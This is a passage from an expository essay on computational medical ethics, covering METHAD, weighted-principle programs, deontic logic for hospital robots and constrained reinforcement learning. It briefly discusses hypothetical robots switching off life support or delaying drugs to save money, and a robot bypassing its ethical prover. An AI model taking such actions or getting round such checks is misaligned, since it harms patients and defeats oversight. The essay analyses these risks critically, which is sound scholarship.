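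Raising the bonus to 2.52 would give actions that respect autonomy completely lexical priority over all others.

The program also treats 1 and 0.99 completely differently, a second weakness that a larger bonus would not fix. If the doctor has the slightest doubt about the religious patient's autonomy and enters 0.99, the score for accepting his refusal drops from 1.74 to −0.27, and the program recommends trying again. MedEthEx also depended heavily on whether a refusal was fully autonomous, but its user had to choose between only two levels. In this program, any doubt removes the protection. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether a patient can ever be fully autonomous, and they suggest that pressure from a religious leader might count as an external constraint in this case. A user who suspected such pressure would enter a value below 1 and get the opposite advice.

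The jump is also hard to reconcile with the total's intended meaning. Pontier and Hoorn describe the total as an estimate of an action's effect on everyone's utility, for use when working out all the consequences would take too long. A one-per-cent doubt about a man's autonomy is unlikely to make respecting his refusal so much less useful. Pontier and Hoorn could reply that a firm rule produces more utility in the long run than judging each case separately. They argue similarly that someone who could approve of killing one person to save five would probably find other killings more acceptable too. But this reasoning is a reason to have the rule, and it would support a bonus large enough to make the rule hold.

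The scores also leave out other distinctions. Pontier and Hoorn note that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would receive the same scores as the religious refusal, and the program would favour granting it by 1.74 to 0.76. Many countries forbid active euthanasia, and those that permit it usually require hopeless suffering. Yet pain counts as an internal constraint on autonomy, so a patient who suffered enough to qualify under such a law would not count as fully autonomous and would lose the bonus.

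Pontier and Hoorn planned to connect the program to Silicon Coppélia, their model of emotional decision-making for robots. In a medical adviser, they wanted the moral total to settle every conflict. In a companion robot, they were willing to treat moral goals like any others, partly because people may find morally perfect characters boring. The robot's other goals could then override a patient's refusal.

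### Asking people for the weights

Instead of choosing weights by hand, one could ask people how much each principle matters to them. *The four principles* (Page, 2012) tried this with 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. It treated confidentiality and truth-telling as separate principles alongside the usual four, which made 15 pairs. For each pair, the students chose the more important principle and rated from 1 to 9 how much more important it was.

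Page converted the answers into weights with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a standard tool for decisions with several criteria. If a student rates autonomy 5 times as important as beneficence, the method enters 5 for that comparison and 1/5 for its reverse. It then finds the set of weights that best fits all the student's comparisons. Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25. Justice, autonomy and confidentiality each averaged 0.16, beneficence 0.15 and truth-telling 0.12. Individual students' weights varied widely. One student gave non-maleficence 0.48, and another gave it 0.07 and confidentiality 0.47.

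The students had already judged four medical scenarios, including one about a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses and one about a patient's wish to end their life. They rated how ethical the action in each was and said whether they would do the same. If people decided by weighing principles, students who put more weight on autonomy should have been more favourable to actions that respected it. Page found no significant correlation between any weight and any judgment. The largest of the 24 correlations with the ethical ratings was 0.17 in size, and the one between autonomy and the end-of-life scenario was 0.12.

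A study of 94 people can easily miss a weak relationship, and Page notes that the weights varied too little to predict much. The students' ratings were also inconsistent. Someone who rates one principle twice as important as a second, and the second three times as important as a third, should rate the first six times as important as the third. The students averaged 0.32 on the method's index of inconsistency, where the recommended maximum is 0.10. Removing the most inconsistent students did not change the average weights.

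Page suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters, which would make a general weight almost meaningless. She thinks it is more likely that researchers lack a model of how people use principles to make decisions. Either explanation is a problem for a program that applies the same three weights to every patient. The study is weaker evidence against the idea that doctors ought to weigh duties consistently, because it measured only what psychology students do.

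The students' averages also show that a fixed bonus can be too small when the weights change. If the averages are scaled so that autonomy keeps a weight of 1, non-maleficence gets about 1.56 and beneficence about 0.94. Accepting the religious refusal then scores 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5, and trying again scores −0.5 + 2.5 = 2. The doctor would try again to persuade him despite the bonus of 2, which would now have to be 5 to guarantee that his refusal prevailed.

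### METHAD: weights learned from cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, an advisory program from the Technical University of Munich. A computer derived its weights from cases that ethicists had already decided. It has no bonus or fixed rule for autonomy. The earlier programs, MedEthEx and its weighted successor, handle only refusals, while METHAD covers decisions to start, continue or stop almost any treatment, including treatment for children and for patients who cannot decide for themselves.

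METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted causal connections. It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others stand for principles such as beneficence. An increase in one concept raises another if the connection between them is positive and lowers it if the connection is negative.

Each node multiplies each value it receives by the weight of its connection and adds the results. An S-shaped curve converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the autonomy node receives the patient's decision-making capacity with a weight of 2 and adulthood with a weight of 1 (both weights are invented). A competent adult has a value of 1 for each, so the sum is 3, which a common S-shaped curve converts to 0.95. For an adult without capacity, the sum is 1 and the result is 0.73. The node passes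 this value to other nodes, such as the one for following the patient's preference, and the network repeats the process until its values settle. The final node's value is the recommendation, from 0 for strong opposition to the treatment to 1 for strong support.

Meier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the weights. The algorithm starts with a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of weights for the map. It tests each guess on the training cases and keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers. It then combines the best guesses into a new generation and occasionally changes a weight at random, so that the search is not limited to the weights it began with. It stops when the recommendations are close enough or have not improved for a set number of generations.

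Meier and colleagues considered deep neural networks but rejected them because these networks need far more examples and their internal connections have no obvious meaning. Logical rules like those MedEthEx learned are easy to read, but the researchers thought complicated cases would require a very long list of them.

### What METHAD asks about a patient

The user gives METHAD up to 20 facts about each case. For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely it is to do so. For non-maleficence, the user enters how much the treatment could shorten life or reduce its quality, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk. A slider records whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one, since the two can conflict when a treatment such as dialysis prolongs life but makes it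 less pleasant.

METHAD has a separate entry for probability, which MoralDM and MedEthEx lacked. Users also enter how the patient would fare without the treatment, because an extra month may be a great gain for one person and a trivial one for another. Quality of life is harder to enter because people who have never lived with a disability often underestimate how good life with it can be. Meier and colleagues therefore let users choose a questionnaire suited to the illness and enter the result.

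For autonomy, the user rates the patient as fully, moderately, marginally or not capable of deciding. If capacity is impaired, METHAD should turn to an advance directive, a document recording the patient's wishes in case they later cannot express them. It asks the user how well the directive fits the present decision. If there is no suitable directive, it should rely on a surrogate, such as a close relative, and take account of how well that person knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, only benefit and harm should count.

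Meier and colleagues left justice out of METHAD because choosing one theory of justice over another would have built a political position into the program. Some theories aim for the greatest total benefit, others for equal access or individual freedom, and countries organise their health care around different ones. METHAD therefore considers one patient at a time and leaves the user to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

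### How often METHAD agreed with ethicists

The training material was 69 cases from seven published collections. Meier and colleagues wanted to imitate the decisions of clinical ethics committees, the hospital groups that advise on hard cases. They rejected court rulings, because what is legal may not be ethical, and public surveys, because real cases are too detailed for a survey. Many of the collections suggested an answer. Where they did not, the project's own ethics team decided what a committee would most likely have said, so some of the verdicts are informed guesses by colleagues of the people who built the program.

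The researchers split the cases into thirds, trained METHAD on two and tested it on the other, then repeated this until each third had been the test set once. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten versions for each split and averaged the results. They counted an output of 0.5 or more as support for the treatment.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
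|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, abortion and the beginning of life | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The 75% is the figure to judge METHAD by, because METHAD had already been given the answers to the training cases. It represents about 17 of the 23 cases in each test. How good that is depends on how many of the 69 answers favoured treatment. If two thirds did, a program that always recommended treatment would agree with about 67% of them.

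Agreement is also a crude measure. If METHAD gives 0.45 and the ethicists' answer is 0.6, the result counts as wrong, but 0.55 counts as right when their answer is 1, even though it is further off. Meier and colleagues therefore also report the average distance from the ethicists' answers, which was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

### The competent refusal

METHAD's first recommendations were worst for competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. Its scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' scores. If the ethicists had answered 0.1, for example, METHAD would have given between 0.4 and 0.7, and the upper part of that range counts as advice to override the patient.

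The training cases explain why. Most patients want a treatment that will help them a lot at little risk, so benefit and the patient's wishes agreed in most cases. METHAD learned that such treatments should go ahead, but it had too few cases to learn that the patient's wishes should prevail when the two conflict. Meier and colleagues added variations of the existing cases in which autonomy decided the answer. In a later example, METHAD's support for a life-saving treatment rises sharply as it processes the medical benefits, then falls as it processes the patient's competent refusal, and it ends by advising against treatment.

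MedEthEx learned almost the same lesson from a single patient's case, because its rules had to fit every training case exactly. METHAD's genetic algorithm optimizes overall fit to the training cases, so it can score well while getting a rare kind of case badly wrong. The weight METHAD gives to a patient's refusal therefore depends on how many refusals its designers include in the training cases.

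The repair seems to have worked, given the 92% agreement on refusals in testing, but it does not guarantee that a competent refusal will always prevail. Because every node's value lies between 0 and 1, a designer could guarantee this by giving a competent refusal a negative connection to the recommendation that outweighs all the positive ones combined. This would have the same effect as a large enough bonus. METHAD's learned weights may or may not have this property, and a treatment more beneficial than any in the training cases could still outweigh a refusal.

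Meier and colleagues noticed the error and knew which examples to add because the right response to a competent patient's refusal of treatment is largely settled in ethics and law. In cases where nobody is sure of the answer, the same bias towards treatment could go unnoticed.

Unlike the earlier programs, METHAD advises on whether to give the two men the antibiotic they refuse, and the doctor may not force it on either of them. Its questions about autonomy cover capacity, age and recorded wishes, but not whether a refusal comes from fear or conviction. If the doctor rates both men as fully capable, METHAD will treat them alike, and it cannot suggest another conversation with the frightened man.

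### The critics and the reply

*METHAD*, the project website of Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists 26 publications that comment on the work. Many of them question whether imitating ethics committees is a sensible aim.

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare METHAD with programs that look for lung cancer in scans. Those programs can outperform radiologists because they train on scans where radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. No comparable test shows when an ethics committee was wrong, so a program trained only on committees' verdicts can at best equal the committees.

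They also think the training cases are rather obvious. It is fairly clear that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the surgery is painful but very likely to save his life. It was much less clear whether Charlie Gard, a British baby with a fatal illness, should spend three months in intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. The balance between pain and benefit that works in the easy case may not work in the hard one, where committees most need help.

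Demaree-Cotton and colleagues do see a use for METHAD's visible weights, because people often cannot tell which considerations produced their moral intuitions. A committee that disagreed with METHAD could look at how much weight the system gave to beneficence, for example, and explain why that was too little in this case. METHAD could also pool the verdicts of many committees, which might cancel out the quirks of any one of them.

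Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also suggest training a program on a very large number of ordinary people's judgments about simple cases. This would provide far more data but bring back the problem with MoralDM, since lay judgments include omission bias. They partly anticipate this, saying that researchers may first need to check that irrelevant details of wording do not change the judgments.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that METHAD leans towards treatment. One reason they give is that it has no neutral midpoint, since an output of exactly 0.5 counts as support. This is unlikely to matter much, because few outputs will be exactly 0.5. Their better reason is that METHAD counts the outcomes of treatment twice, once as benefits and once as harms, and leaves out justice, which might count against those outcomes. This is consistent with METHAD's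 early errors about competent refusals, which favoured treatment.

They prefer their own model, which scores the person, the act and the consequences separately and assigns 0 where information is missing. At first, they would let a machine decide only when all three scores support the same judgment. This is cautious, but it would exclude the religious refusal and almost every other case that reaches an ethics committee.

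In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) object more strongly to the omission of justice. They consider any such program unethical without it, because unequal access to care affects the decisions the program advises on. Justice rarely changes the answer when one adult refuses treatment, but it matters more when a family requests expensive treatment that will probably fail. METHAD agreed with ethicists in only 60% of the tests on futile treatment. The omission of justice may be part of the reason, though nine cases are too few to tell. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also warn that people tend to hold on to the first piece of evidence they receive. A committee that saw METHAD's number before its discussion might stay close to it.

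Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *AIgorithmic Ethics*, doubt that there was a problem to solve. They call METHAD an example of "technical sweetness", the appeal of building a satisfying solution whether or not anyone needs it, and complain that its designers never explained why a program was the right way to help with ethical decisions. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* reports a different worry from the bioethicist Craig Klugman. He points out that a person trying to save a hospital money would notice and reconsider if the plan left patients dying, whereas he thinks an AI cannot check itself in this way. That is a good reason not to let METHAD act alone, but a weaker objection to using it as an adviser whose recommendations can be ignored.

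In *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), Meier and colleagues answer some of the commentaries on METHAD. The abstract separates specific objections to how they developed it from the general question of whether anyone should use such systems. They had wanted to start a debate on that question, and their original article already rules out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future. Meier told Relias Media that they had not set out to build a product to replace human decisions. They suggest using METHAD to train students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee.

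These limits address the fear that METHAD will replace committees, but they do less to answer the complaint that it only imitates them. A student could learn more from the casebooks themselves, because METHAD gets their answers wrong a quarter of the time. Informal guidance is also riskier than it sounds, because a patient's family is less able than a committee to recognise a bad recommendation.

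### Later assessments

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) compares METHAD with three other medical programs, including one that flags cardiac arrest in emergency calls without giving reasons. Hildt considers METHAD highly interpretable because every node has a name and every connection has a known weight. However, its output may show that "autonomy" or "best interest" weighed heavily without specifying what either means for this patient, and people from different cultures may understand the words differently. She also finds the 0.5 cut-off arbitrary. In her view, anyone who lets a program make moral decisions gives up some autonomy over their own values, however clear the program's explanations are.

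Chatbots based on large language models can now also give ethical advice, and they accept a case in ordinary language instead of 20 numbers. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with ChatGPT, using a case that other researchers gave to ChatGPT in 2023. In the case, a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section that her doctor thinks she and her baby need. ChatGPT discussed each of the four principles and handled beneficence and justice well. But its answer implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake would be ethically the same as overriding it to protect the baby. Meier thinks only the danger to the baby could justify overriding her refusal.

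ChatGPT and METHAD are built very differently, yet both had the most trouble with a competent patient whose refusal of treatment puts only herself at risk. The comparison does not show how current chatbots would respond, because it rests on one case and a model that is several generations old. Meier cautions that one model's faults may not appear in its successors.

The differences in format are likely to last longer. ChatGPT explained its reasoning in words but did not recommend an action, while METHAD gives a definite number without an argument. A chatbot's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. METHAD's weights do produce its output, but a reader has to work out what they mean. Meier would like a tool that combines a precise verdict with a justification in words. He considers METHAD's 75% far too low for clinical use and thinks people should make the real decisions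 for now.

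## Intensive-care robots and obligations derived from outcomes

A formal proof gives a definite verdict and reasoning that anyone can check step by step. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that hospital robots should act only when a computer can prove that the action is permissible. People first choose an ethical code. Programmers then write it in a deontic logic and add facts about the hospital, such as its floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, tries to determine whether the proposed action is permissible. If it cannot reach a verdict, the robot stops and waits for its human overseers.

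Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot that has passed every test may still misbehave in the next case. They did not favour any ethical theory. A hospital could use a utilitarian code to set painkiller doses and still have a strict rule about mercy killing. The same laboratory later formalised the principle of double effect.

### Two robots and four codes

The example takes place overnight in an intensive-care unit in 2020, 14 years after the paper was written. One robot looks after a patient who is on life support but should recover. It could switch off the life support without human authorisation so that her organs could save five people on waiting lists. A second robot looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug, and it could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

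The best outcome is that neither robot delays the drug or ends life support. Delaying the drug is bad, ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote these ranks as symbols, such as (+!!) for the best, because readers might take numbers as measurements of utility. They then wrote four codes and asked whether each one guaranteed the best outcome.

| Code | First robot ought to | Second robot ought to | Possible outcomes | Best outcome proved? |
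|---|---|---|---|---|
| J (harsh utilitarian) | End life support | No instruction | Second worst or worst | No |
| J* (J extended) | End life support | Delay the drug | Worst | No |
| O (common sense) | No instruction | Give the drug on time | Best or second worst | No |
| O* (O extended) | Keep life support on | Give the drug on time | Best | Yes |

Code O fails only because it leaves the first robot free to kill its patient. The proof for O* is short. Each robot ought to refrain from the harmful action and does what it ought to do, and the result is ranked as the best outcome.

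The second step is an assumption. Its formal statement mentions only what a robot is obliged to be obliged to do, but in the logic that Bringsjord and colleagues used, having an obligation implies being obliged to have it, so the assumption covers every obligation. The assumption could still fail for a robot with a faulty motor.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, reproduced the result with a simpler logic that has a symbol for "it ought to be that" but none for agents or choices. They gave their prover, Hyper, the assumptions that O* was in force and that some outcome other than the best was permitted. Hyper found a contradiction, in about 2.6 seconds according to *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015), a short version of the paper. The example therefore does not need the original logic's most distinctive feature, the ability to derive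 obligations from the values of outcomes.

### How dominance creates an obligation

The philosopher John Horty set out that logic in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). He built it on stit logic, short for "sees to it that", which represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete path through the tree is called a history, and each choice leaves only some histories open. An agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every history that the agent's choice leaves open.

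Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, illustrate this with a car that skids on a slippery patch, which may change lanes without seeing to it that it does. They also define a stricter version of "seeing to it", which requires that the result could have failed to happen, so nobody sees to it that the sun rises.

Horty assigns a value to each history and compares choices by sure-thing reasoning. One choice dominates another if its outcomes are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that something happens if every optimal choice guarantees it.

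The two robots provide an example with two actions and two states. The numbers are invented, but they preserve the ranking.

| | Second robot gives the drug | Second robot delays it |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps life support on | 10 | −2 |
| First robot ends life support | −8 | −10 |

The first robot can decide without knowing or controlling what the second will do, because keeping life support on is better whether the drug arrives on time (10 against −8) or not (−2 against −10). It is the only optimal choice, so the first robot ought to keep life support on. Comparing the columns in the same way shows that the second robot ought to give the drug.

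Horty's definition thus derives both obligations in O* from the ranking of outcomes. It also rules out J and J*, because in his logic an agent cannot be obliged both to do something and not to do it. Bringsjord and colleagues instead wrote all four codes by hand and used the ranking only to choose between them.

This protects the patient if someone changes the ranking. Suppose a hospital counted the five people who need organs and added 40 to the value of both outcomes in which the first robot ends life support, raising them to 32 and 30. Both would then exceed every value in the row above, so by Horty's definition the robot ought to kill its patient. Bringsjord and colleagues explicitly reject this conclusion, even if some forms of utilitarianism support it. Under O* as they wrote it, the robot must keep life support on no matter how many people are waiting for organs.

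Dominance also doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another. If the worst outcome were worth 0 instead of −10, keeping life support on would be better by 18 in one column and worse by 2 in the other. Neither choice would dominate, so both would count as optimal, and the first robot would have no obligation either way.

### Ability and knowledge

Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, compare ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Horty's logic implies the version about ability, in which an agent ought to bring something about only if one of the available choices guarantees it. A surgeon whose operation succeeds 99 times out of 100 can therefore be obliged to operate, but cannot be obliged to save the patient. This result is awkward for medicine, where few treatments guarantee an outcome.

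The agent may also be unable to tell which choice is right. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses Horty's puzzle about a hidden coin. A correct bet on how it landed wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and declining to bet wins €5. Since the coin has already landed, the correct bet is the best choice, so the player ought to gamble, although half the possible bets lose.

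A doctor faces the same problem if a patient has one of two infections, each with its own cure, and a third drug works moderately well against both. The definition obliges her to give one of the two specific drugs, even if she cannot tell which infection he has. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a subjective "ought", which compares each choice across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. The player is then no longer obliged to gamble, but is not obliged to decline either.

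### A rule in the values or beside them

The case of the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic shows how Horty's definition differs from a rule that is independent of utility. Suppose that treatment is worth 100 and no treatment is worth 10, and that there are two possible states, one in which another conversation would persuade him and one in which it would not. Accepting his refusal is worth 10 in both states. Trying again is worth 100 in the first and 10 in the second. Trying again is never worse and sometimes better, so under Horty's definition the doctor ought to try again.

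His right to refuse counts only if a designer includes it in the values, for example as a penalty for pressing him. With a penalty of 40, trying again is worth 60 if another conversation would save him and −30 if it would not. This is better than accepting his refusal in the first case and worse in the second, so the doctor has no obligation either way. She ought to accept his refusal only if the penalty is at least 90, because accepting must be at least as good as trying again even when another conversation would save him. A more valuable treatment would require a higher penalty, whereas a separate rule against pressing him would need no adjustment.

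The values do not have to measure welfare. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call them "deontic utility" and leave the word "utility" open to interpretation. Murakami, who worked out axioms for Horty's logic, reports in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007) that every consistent formula has a model in which each outcome is worth either 0 or 1. A designer could therefore represent any consistent set of duties by marking outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, without measuring any benefits, but she would have to know the duties first.

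Van Berkel and Lyon had already described a version without utilities in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) and showed how to translate its models into Horty's. A program can therefore use the formal language of choice and obligation without deriving duties from good outcomes.

### What a proof leaves open

A prover using J* could prove that the first robot ought to kill its patient, and the proof would be as sound as the one for O*, because soundness means only that the conclusion follows from the code. The hospital staff avoid this result by choosing O* based on a ranking that people also supplied.

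The facts the robot reasons from can also be wrong. The example defines the forbidden action as ending life support without human authorisation. If a clerk recorded an authorisation for the wrong patient, the robot could prove that switching off that patient's ventilator did not break the rule. Simplifying the rule to "never end life support" would remove this danger, but the robot would then keep a competent patient on life support even if the patient had refused it.

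A contradictory code is more dangerous, because standard logic allows a prover to derive anything from a contradiction. Suppose an overseer accidentally put J and O* in force together. The first robot would have a duty both to end life support and to keep it on, which is a contradiction in this logic. The prover could then derive the worst outcome as well as the best, and because it could derive the best, the combined code would pass the test that selected O*. Furbach and colleagues treat checking a code for consistency as a separate task for their prover, and a hospital would have to run this check first.

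Contradictions can also arise from codes that look reasonable. Bringsjord and colleagues give a medical version of a paradox by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery, and it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient. Jones fails to operate, and standard deontic logic then implies both that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to.

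In their survey *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (2017), Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a logic of conditional obligations that avoids the contradiction by ranking situations from better to worse. But the logic cannot derive the obvious conclusion that Jones, having failed to operate, ought to keep quiet. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged the problem, which matters in a hospital because robots will work with people who sometimes neglect their duties.

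Stopping to consult people is not always safe either. If the second robot suspends its work while the overseers deliberate, its patient waits for the painkiller, the harm O* was meant to prevent. Bringsjord (2006) said in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* that robots needed human help because machines were such "dim reasoners". Machines have since become much better at proving theorems, but a better prover would not correct a mistaken code or a false medical record.

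The robot must also be unable to bypass the prover. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical controls will otherwise be "dangerously brittle". A proof about one program offers little protection if another program can send commands directly to the ventilator.

### From guarantees to probabilities

Expected Act Utilitarianism replaces dominance with expected utility, so it can derive duties when the outcomes of treatments are uncertain. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) set out the logic and extend it from single actions to whole policies, which specify the action to take in each situation.

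An action's value is the average value of the best actions available in the situations it might lead to, weighted by the probability of each situation. An agent ought to see to it that something is true if every action with the highest value guarantees it. The guaranteed statement can be about a probability, so the surgeon in the earlier example could now be obligated to see to it that the patient survives with a probability of at least 0.99, provided that operating has the highest value.

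In the antibiotic case, if the chance of persuading the patient is one in three, a penalty of 40 is enough to oblige the doctor to accept the refusal, compared with 90 under dominance.

The 2024 paper also shows how to impose a rule on an agent that already has a different goal. In its example, a drone carries a heart for transplant across a windy city and earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The fastest route crosses a playground, where an accident could expose children to hazardous material. The rule requires the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75.

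The policy with the highest reward has an expected utility of 142 but breaks the rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjusted it in small steps, moving towards compliance whenever the probability of avoiding the playground fell below 0.75 and towards higher reward otherwise. The adjusted policy had an expected utility of almost 120. Following the rule therefore lowered expected utility by about 22 points, a figure that designers could discuss with the hospital and the children's parents. A method that averaged the two aims avoided the playground almost always, but its expected utility fell below 110.

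### Improving a policy without breaking its rule

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed another way to find such policies. They tested it on two small abstract models, not on a medical application. They mention a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps with showering and makes breakfast, but only to motivate the problem.

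Their agent has two value functions. The explicit one measures its task:

V(s) = the expected total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from state s

R is the reward for each state the agent enters, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second function has the same form but uses a hidden reward for fulfilling the duty. In theory, the duty has lexical priority, so the agent should choose the policy with the highest task value from among those that maximise the duty value.

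Makarova and Abbas never calculate the duty value. To assign it, they would need to know which histories fulfil the duty, and the formula that states the duty already specifies this. They acknowledge that this seems to make a separate duty value unnecessary, contrary to the idea in stit logic that obligations come from utilities. In practice, the formula is a hard constraint on the policy and contains a probability threshold. If no policy satisfies the formula, the method cannot start.

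The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. It calculates the policy's task value and, for each state, the probability that an agent following the policy from there will comply with the rule. It then goes through the states one at a time:

1. For each available action, it calculates the probability of compliance if the agent takes that action once and then follows the current policy.
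2. It discards every action for which this probability is below the required level.
3. It picks the remaining action with the highest task value and adopts it if it improves on the current one.

The algorithm stops when a full pass through the states leaves the policy unchanged. Makarova and Abbas present a theorem that the final policy satisfies the rule and is a local optimum, meaning no permitted change in a single state would improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require several changes at once.

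The first step has a flaw that could matter for a home-care robot. Suppose the robot must give someone a tablet with a probability of at least 0.8, and its policy is to hand over the tablet as soon as it and the person are both in the kitchen. It could tidy up first, with a 10% chance that the person leaves and misses the tablet. The algorithm permits this change because tidying once and then handing over the tablet succeeds with a probability of 0.9. But a policy assigns one action to each state, so once tidying replaces handing over the tablet, the robot will tidy whenever it finds the person in the kitchen and never hand over the tablet.

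If tidying earns more reward, the algorithm will adopt this policy and keep it. So, contrary to the theorem, an update can break the rule when a policy can return to the same state. Makarova and Abbas did check the final policies in their experiments against the rule. A designer could fix the flaw by recalculating the probability for the whole new policy before accepting each change.

Their first test model has four states, and the rule requires the agent to reach one of them with a probability of at least 0.4. The algorithm raised the task value from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible under the rule. In this model, the same changes also raised the probability of compliance from 0.44 to 1.

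The second model represents a robot on a grid and has six states. Under a rule that the robot must reach a certain square with a probability of at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a task value of 26.03, although the best policy that satisfied the rule was worth 78.71. The best policy differed from this one in its actions in two states. The starting policy already included one of those two actions, but it was worth only 14.64 without the other, and the algorithm replaced that action because doing so raised the value immediately.

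Makarova and Abbas therefore let the algorithm sometimes choose at random from the actions it had not discarded. They tried this with a stricter rule, which required at least a 0.85 probability that the robot would reach a goal without entering a hazard. In one run, a random change lowered the task value from 149.71 to 149.53, and the next change raised it to 168.42, the best possible. Even the most successful setting, which chose at random 40% of the time, found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

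## Double effect and pain relief that may shorten life

A program can apply a rule such as "do not end life support" by checking only what an agent is about to do. The doctrine of double effect also depends on what the agent intends and how any harm comes about. It permits an action with both good and bad effects if the agent does not intend the bad effects, does not use them to produce the good ones, and achieves enough benefit to justify the harm. The laboratory that designed the intensive-care robots later turned the doctrine into a set of logical conditions.

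In the standard medical example, a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may bring his death forward. The doctrine of double effect permits this if she is trying to relieve the pain, but it does not permit her to kill him in order to end the pain. Doctors also apply the doctrine to palliative sedation, in which they lower a patient's consciousness to relieve suffering that nothing else relieves. *Palliative sedation*, the Swiss recommendations by Beauverd, Mazzoli and colleagues, lists double effect, proportionality and autonomy as the main ethical principles in the literature on this treatment.

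### Whether opioids and sedation shorten life

Researchers cannot randomly assign dying patients to sedation or untreated suffering, so they compare patients who received sedation with similar patients who did not. *Lessons from the literature* (2022) summarises a Japanese study that recruited adults with advanced cancer from 23 palliative care units and adjusted for differences between the two groups. *Effect of continuous deep sedation on survival in the last days* gives the study's results for 1,625 patients, of whom 156 received continuous deep sedation. Their risk of death at any given time was 1.06 times that of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.33, so the study does not rule out an increase in risk. However, half of the patients died within 81 hours of the start of the comparison, so even an increase at the top of that range would typically shorten life by hours.

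Park, Ahn and colleagues, in *Association between continuous deep sedation and survival time*, matched 311 sedated cancer patients in Korea with 311 unsedated ones and found that the sedated patients lived longer. This does not show that sedation prolongs life, because the researchers had to estimate a sedation start date for the unsedated patients, who had none, and an error in that estimate would distort the comparison. Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina (2026), in *Propofol for palliative sedation*, report median survival of 10 days with sedation and 9 without in an Austrian study, and 34 days with sedation and 25 without in another Korean study. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on survival as very low.

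Sedation usually begins shortly before death. *Symptom burden profiles and applied medication strategies* reports a median duration of about 36 hours, which leaves little time for a lack of food or fluids to affect survival. The risk of shortening life is greater for patients who could have lived longer. A nurse interviewed for *Palliative care nursing and moral coherence* describes patients who are sedated when they can still eat and drink and might have months to live, but who die within weeks. Beauverd and colleagues recommend continuous deep sedation until death only for patients with a week or less to live. *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024) has no such limit. It recommends that doctors decide about fluids separately from sedation and use the lowest dose that relieves the suffering.

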